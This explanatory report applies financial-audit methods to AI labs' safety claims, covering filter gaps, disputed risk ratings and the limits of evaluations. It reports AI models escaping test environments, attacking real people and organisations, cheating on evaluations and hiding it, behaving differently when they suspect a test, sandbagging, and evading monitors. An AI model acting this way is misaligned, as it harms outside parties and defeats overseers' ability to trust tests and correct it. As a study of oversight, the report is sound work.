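OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Someone who believes that a delay would help a more careless rival could easily use that belief to excuse a generous reading of an ambiguous test result, since avoiding the delay would seem to contribute to safety. The person would not need to be greedy or cynical, and sincerity might make the temptation stronger.

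The labs reply that the argument is correct. They say a leading lab can study dangers that appear only in the strongest models, develop safeguards that others copy, and advise governments from experience. Coxon rejected the idea that private companies should take such gambles at all. The fraud triangle can't settle that dispute, because a belief can serve as an excuse whether or not it is true.

Directors can still check how a lab uses the argument. The danger of falling behind is the same whether a model passes or fails a safety test, so the argument favours release either way. If it appears in the record of a release decision, a director should ask what test result would have changed the decision.

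### Labs can gain by exaggerating too

While an embezzler gains by making the missing sum look smaller, a lab can gain by either overstating or understating its models' abilities, depending on the audience.

Before a release, a lab has reason to understate risk, since a higher rating can mean expensive safeguards or a delay. With investors and customers, it has reason to overstate what its models can do. It may also gain by overstating danger, because a dangerous model sounds powerful and strict rules can burden smaller competitors. When OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it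 had supported exempted smaller companies.

Some evidence counts against the accusation of fearmongering. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down "quite a lot", which a company would be unlikely to do if it used fear to attract investors. But a lab could emphasise danger to lawmakers and play it down to shareholders. One statement can also serve two purposes. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level was a warning, but some customers will have taken it as a recommendation.

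Labs can create either impression without saying anything false. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 3 of 20 attempts. The lab could tell a regulator that the model usually fails and tell a customer that it can break into networks. Both statements leave out that an attacker with 20 tries would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

A verifier therefore has to test for all three kinds of misstatement. To catch understated risk, the verifier tries harder than the lab did to get the model to show the ability in question. To catch overstated capability, the verifier sets new tasks and counts the failures. If a lab reports frightening behaviour, the verifier repeats the test without unusual prompts or hints to see whether the behaviour still occurs. A complete log of attempts, including the time, tools and help the model had, is useful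 for all three checks.

Comparing what a lab tells different audiences takes less work. It would have exposed Theranos, which gave investors and insurers incompatible accounts of its finances. On Mowshowitz's reading, AI that improves AI is central to Anthropic's business plan. It is also one of the dangers that Anthropic's risk reports assess. A lab can consistently hope for an ability next year and say that today's models lack it. But if a sales document and a risk report describe the same model on the same date, their claims about that ability should match.

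### Where to look first

The fraud triangle is most useful for deciding what to check first. At a lab, its elements overlap most when a result is close to a threshold, a launch is weeks away and only the lab holds the raw data. A reviewer with a few days should start there and give the lab little notice of which logs they will open.

The fraud triangle cannot show that anyone lied. The PCAOB tells auditors to "avoid assumptions that management is honest or dishonest", and points out that a missing contract may have been misfiled. Suppose a reviewer finds that a lab's plan called for ten hours of testing and the log shows two. If the lab has said it followed the plan, that statement is false, whether a deadline, a broken server or a wish to avoid bad news cut the testing short. To establish a lie, the reviewer would need evidence that the people who made the statement knew it was false, such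 as an email, an earlier draft or a witness.

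## Where have labs' safety claims proved false, unsupported or disputed?

Public disputes over labs' safety claims in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about whether a statement was true or well supported, and seldom about whether anyone lied. Anthropic appears in more of them than any other lab, largely because it publishes more about its own failures.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from the people, mostly hired through outside vendors, who talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access without these filters, and that most could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

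The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. With logging off, the staff who review suspicious requests never received any from these platforms, so they could not tell whether alerts were missing or there was no misuse.

Anthropic wrote its February 2026 risk report while the filters were still off. It rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of weapon as very low, but it had not considered the contractor platforms. In August it disclosed the gap and raised its February rating to low. No outsider seems to have noticed the problem before then.

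Anthropic then looked for misuse in the old conversations by having one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a few that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

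That evidence is useful but weakest where the danger was greatest. Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff left about 350 of the 378 flagged red-teaming conversations unread. If 20 of the 378 had been dangerous, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 20 about 18% of the time. Nobody read the conversations that the model did not flag, so a person who split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts might have escaped notice.

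Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. They had access to that model without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had taken the model itself or any customer data.

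### Right conclusion, weak evidence

METR objected to a different part of Anthropic's February report, on whether AI could automate research and thereby cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had rated that risk as very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR said the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

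The size of the survey matters more than one blank answer. A survey of 15 people could find no one who says the model could replace a researcher, even if 18% of all staff would say so. A random sample of 15 would produce that result about 5% of the time.

METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked a step in its argument, because AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it fully automated it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the February report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic planned changes to the public version in response, but in its updated review METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

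METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. It suspected the model might have other troubling behaviours that nobody had detected, and recommended more work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it might be in a test.

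Such criticism matters to directors even though the reviewers accepted the conclusion both times. Anthropic will use similar arguments for stronger models, and the kind of outside evidence that justified the February rating despite the criticism may not be available for them.

### Is 1.97 "not yet" 2?

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor is part of an early-warning threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must plausibly be the reason.

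METR read a private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. Anthropic's private central estimate was a factor of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

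At 1.97 times the old pace, a year's progress takes only about three days longer than the six months it would take at twice the pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it did not show how close the company was to its own threshold or how unsure it was.

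METR published its own measurements in November, twelve weeks after Anthropic's report, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main calculation, based on a composite of many benchmark scores, gave 1.9 with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

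METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the August report covers. Around the start of November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Some of this disagreement is about dates, since a statement that was true in July could be false by October. The rest arises because the threshold is a precise cutoff for a quantity that nobody can measure to within 30%.

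Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Altman posted that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Because the model had passed all three sets of warning tests, OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

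Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting some of those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that a High rating for cybersecurity also required protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that its framework required this only when the hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

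OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model. OpenAI may have been explaining what it had always meant or adjusting the rule to fit the release. An internal document from before the tests showing how staff understood the rule would be good evidence either way.

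OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for working autonomously. OpenAI had also assumed that the model had the hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but that the model lacked autonomy because the proxy tests had not shown it. Treating autonomy the same way as hacking would have triggered the extra safeguards.

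The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI says in its framework that it will "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin thought the models appeared to meet the definition of Critical, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026). But Johnston had some doubt, because the definition requires a model to find flaws of every severity, and the flaws these models found might not have been severe enough.

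OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. It promised a technical report, and in August it announced that it could no longer rule out that level. The July models had reportedly worked alone for days. This shows how quickly OpenAI's reason for omitting the safeguards could no longer hold, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have worked alone that long in February, because the July models were newer.

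### How many incidents?

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later it reported three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, or about 47,000 for each incident.

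In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Casar's letter of 2 September 2026 had asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The earliest of the three went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outsider.

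Even an accurate count of incidents can be misread. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target four times. The count excludes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which a model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The choice of total matters even more. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to do anything similar, so dividing four by that total understates how often models act this way when they can.

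Anthropic's later experiments give a better idea of what its models do when they have the opportunity. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulation may be a poor guide to real behaviour, but the results suggest that the incidents were rare mainly because the models rarely encountered such circumstances.

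Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning suggested they thought they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious case, clearer evidence hardly changed what the model did until it was unmistakable. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

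OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. According to Casar, the company's technical report of 26 August acknowledges that an internal team saw the models communicating without permission in late May, about eight weeks before the public disclosure, but that nobody escalated it.

Casar also asked how often in the past year any model that Anthropic uses internally had acted outside the environment meant to contain it, and complained that the company had not answered. A week after replying to him, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had checked recent internal evaluations and found no model breaking out of its test environment to reach forbidden outside systems. It had found several faulty set-ups that models made use of, without harm to anyone outside. This answers only part of Casar's question, because Anthropic's models also do work inside the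 company other than evaluations.

The incidents also matter for Anthropic's risk ratings, which depend partly on its ability to notice when a model misbehaves. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not notice these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic has since added monitors that can stop a run midway, and says they reliably catch this behaviour. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as having no real-world stakes.

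### Promises that changed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its protections could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with more disclosure, including the regular risk reports and a published roadmap of planned protections. This has been somewhat useful, since one of those reports made the filter gap public. But disclosure is not an equivalent substitute for a customer or employee who had relied on the promise to pause, because a report can describe a danger without obliging anyone to stop.

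In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February change among their reasons. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. Signers with such different aims probably don't share one objection, and their signatures are not evidence about any particular model. The organisers are right that Anthropic withdrew the promise, but it did so openly rather than claiming to keep the promise while breaking it.

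A change in a threshold's wording can be harder to spot. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic said its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. An investor who checked only whether the models were below the threshold would have found that they were in both February and August, although the August models might well have crossed the old threshold.

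Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He expects any leading lab to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous despite being below it. He therefore takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He may be right about what labs will do, but if they act this way, a threshold is much less useful to anyone who must decide in advance whether to rely on it.

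### Missing papers at Google, xAI and Meta

Most of the known problems at other labs were visible to outsiders. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, though the public could already use the model. A short card followed about three weeks later, and several outside experts complained that it contained too little information about safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

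Elon Musk's company xAI had made the same commitment in Seoul. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but the Midas Project noticed that it had missed the deadline. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published the final framework and a model card in late August, about six weeks after releasing the model.

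Outsiders could also test one of xAI's safeguards without access to the company's records, because it applied to a product they could use. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, xAI's social network X announced new restrictions. Reuters reporters then tested Grok and found that it still often made such images, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

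When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked much lower. Meta had mentioned the difference in small print and said it routinely tries out different versions. The claim was about quality, not safety, but testing one version and releasing another would make a safety test worthless. Meta's model card for Llama 4 also described tests related to chemical and biological weapons without giving their results.

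OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

### Why Anthropic fills most of the record

Ranking the labs by number of cases would be a mistake, because the count depends partly on how hard each lab looks for failures and how many it publishes. Suppose two labs each have ten serious failures in a year. One searches hard, finds eight and publishes six. The other finds three and publishes none. The first then looks worse in the public record, although the two are equally unsafe and the second knows less about its own problems.

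The public record probably omits some failures that outsiders cannot see and labs have not disclosed. Outsiders could see that a model card was missing at Google or xAI, but they could not have seen that a filter was off for contractors. The Next Web noted in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. Those rivals may have had no such gap, or they may not have looked for one. Anthropic itself did not check its test records for unauthorised access until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

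A candid report may also be incomplete. The August report somewhat improved Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic, on the assumption that the company had not left out the worst. Anthropic redacted one incident in full from the public version. It had given an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft, and it published the resulting criticism. This included the views that the redacted incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account of it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model's opinion of its own developer deserves some caution, but this model had access to internal material that most human readers lack.

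Investors and customers who mark a lab down for every failure it discloses reward its rivals for staying quiet. They can compare labs better by asking each one the same questions, such as when it last confirmed that its filters covered all traffic and what the check found. Outside evaluators have started to do something similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, during the same month, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside the labs. xAI did not take part.

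## Why is a safety claim harder to check than a bank balance?

A bank balance is among the easiest business claims to check because it is a single number on a given date, and a bank that gains nothing from a false answer keeps its own record. EY could have asked a bank about Wirecard's cash years before the company collapsed. Some of a lab's safety claims are nearly as easy to check, but no independent institution keeps a record of how dangerous a model is.

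### Four audit questions

Auditors judge whether a set of accounts is right by answering narrower questions, four of which have a counterpart at an AI lab.

| Question about accounts | Question about a safety claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: is the cash there? | Does the safeguard exist, and is it on? | The live settings, and the response to a forbidden request |
| Completeness: are any debts missing? | Does the safeguard cover every route to the model? | A list of everything that sends the model requests |
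| Valuation: are the loans worth the stated amount? | Is the risk rating justified? | The argument, and the results that would have changed the rating |
| Timing: does the sale belong to this year? | Was the claim true on the stated date, for the stated version? | Dated logs, and proof of which version the lab tested |

Financial audit methods work well for checking that a safeguard exists. For example, a tester can send a request that a filter should block and see whether it does. These methods also work well for claims about procedures, because procedures leave dated records.

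Completeness is hard to check even in an ordinary audit, because an unrecorded debt leaves no entry in the books. Auditors start outside the books, for example with payments made after the year end, and work back. At a lab, a reviewer could start from the servers that run the models and trace what sends them requests. A reviewer who started from Anthropic's own list of filtered products would probably have missed the gap in its filters, because the company had not considered its contractor platforms.

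The list of models can be incomplete too. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's August risk report covers a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company will use only internally. It also describes a case in which AI agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A reviewer who looked only at public products would have found neither. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one part of a company's systems and draws a conclusion about the whole.

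Valuation is the part of a financial audit that is hardest to apply to safety claims. A bank must estimate how many of its loans will go bad, but it has records of thousands of earlier loans, and later defaults will show whether the estimate was good. There are no past AI catastrophes to compare with a rating of "low". A reviewer can check whether the evidence is real and the argument is coherent, but not whether events that labs rate as low-risk are in fact rare. Financial accounts have a similar weakness when they rely on estimates of the future. Enron, for example, booked estimated profits on energy trades before receiving the money.

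Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks the decisions are usually good and agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but he wants to know what score would have met it. In one exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet in one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Unless Anthropic wrote down in advance what would change the rating, a reader can't tell how close these results came to changing it.

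More access doesn't always settle such questions. METR saw a great deal of confidential material for its November assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic. It reported that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test is valid if it measures what people think it measures. Many AI tests measure success with an automatic check, which may not capture what a user cares about. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

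METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task in a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert 12 hours.

These hours measure difficulty less evenly than they appear to. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

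Test tasks can also differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may reflect which tasks staff choose to give a model, but its size makes a test score a risky forecast of what a model will do at work.

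METR has since added less tidy tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

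Models also cheat, for example by extracting a hidden answer instead of solving the problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

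METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI reviews test records by hand so that cheating does not inflate its published results.

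### Ability that a test fails to draw out

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. But if a lab claims that its model is below a danger threshold, the more worrying error is that the model can do more than the test showed.

In Anthropic's weapons-related exercise, the teams reported significant operational problems. The system card attributes these to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A determined attacker with better tools might therefore get more out of the same model.

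A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely.

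That method works only while a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. AISI has been tracking several properties that make it possible to monitor models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of them are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test can't distinguish between models that pass nearly everything in it, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 100 kilograms can't distinguish a person who weighs 110 from one who weighs 150. In January, METR (2026) wrote that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on that set at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*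 warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November update includes much longer tasks, but few people have the time to complete them so that evaluators can measure how long they take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make an individual model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's score. This is a problem for safety frameworks, because their thresholds depend on the level a particular model has reached.

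### Changes after the test

A company's bank balance for 31 December remains correct for that date. Readers of a system card usually want to know about the model they are using today, and the lab may have changed the model, its instructions, its tools or its filters since the card was written. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them is no longer true.

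It is easy to check whether a lab released the same model file that an evaluator tested. During the test, the evaluator records the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the lab can show the same hash for the released model, the two files match. But the hash does not cover the filters and other software around the model, so the evaluator has to record those settings separately.

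### A model that suspects a test

No ledger changes its figures because an auditor is reading it, but evaluation awareness may change how a model behaves.

On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described results from tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model may not have behaved differently in all of those cases, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

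Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse. Without that estimate, readers don't know how much to discount the good results.

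In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% after peralice added one line telling it that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered a single environment, and a real evaluator would not announce the test so plainly. But it shows that a good test result could understate a model's usual misbehaviour several times over if the model recognises the test.

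People behave better in front of auditors too, which is why auditors make surprise cash counts. A model is harder to surprise, because any of the text and tools that make up the test may reveal that it is being tested. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this. METR wrote that it might become *more* concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

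A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not excuse a failure. In an AISI test last summer, Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise, apparently because it reasoned that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A good result deserves less weight if the model suspected a test, since it might have behaved worse otherwise.

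### How much can a clean result rule out?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instances. In later tests, AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The more trials AISI ran, the more reassuring Opus 4.7's result is.

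If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n*. After 300 such trials the bound is about 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about once in 20 attempts. A 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in a million at the same confidence level, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

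The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the tester recognises every failure. Evaluation awareness undermines the first assumption, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

Random testing can't show that a safeguard will hold against an attacker. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a filter. Three hundred random requests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. A more useful measure is how long skilled people need to break the safeguard. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, about 40 times as long, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture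 yet*. They could still bypass every system they tested.

A second calculation applies when a lab searches its records for incidents and finds none. Suppose the search catches each incident with probability *r*, independently of the others. If there are *k* incidents, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *r*)ᵏ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest number that could plausibly remain, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*):

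| Chance of catching each incident | Incidents that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |

"We searched and found nothing" therefore means little unless the lab also reports how good the search was. A lab can measure that by running the search on known cases. AISI tested its automated cheating monitor this way, on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

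The calculation also assumes that every incident is equally easy to find, which was not true in Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests. The company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The search overlooked the runs that contained the fourth incident, so searching the other runs more thoroughly would not have found it.

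Anthropic's wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If the four were typical, finding them all suggests that the scan catches at least 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. At 47%, it could have missed about four more. But the four may have been unusually easy to find, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like and they all came from tests built by the same partner.

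Someone who knows how the search works can defeat the calculation by hiding every incident in the same way, so that the search misses them all. Dishonest staff can do this, and a model that learns to avoid its monitors might too.

### What is easier to check at a lab

Unlike an auditor, who can't rerun Enron's year 2000 with a different finance chief, an evaluator can rerun a model and change one thing at a time. peralice measured the effect of a single sentence this way. If a lab claims that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a second team can repeat the test on the same model with its own requests. Copying the model costs almost nothing, so several teams can examine it at the same time.

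Settings and logs are also easier to search than a company's paper files. Financial auditors usually examine a sample of transactions, whereas Anthropic could scan hundreds of millions of transcripts automatically. A reviewer can ask to see the code that decides which traffic goes through a filter. A similar check of FTX's code would have exposed Alameda's special treatment in minutes. These methods work only if the lab has kept the logs and lets an outsider read them.

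The attack on real people during AISI's test shows how much a second, separate investigation can add. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and AISI found similar problems in other companies' models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because the models detected the test.

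## Who should choose, pay and give access to outside evaluators?

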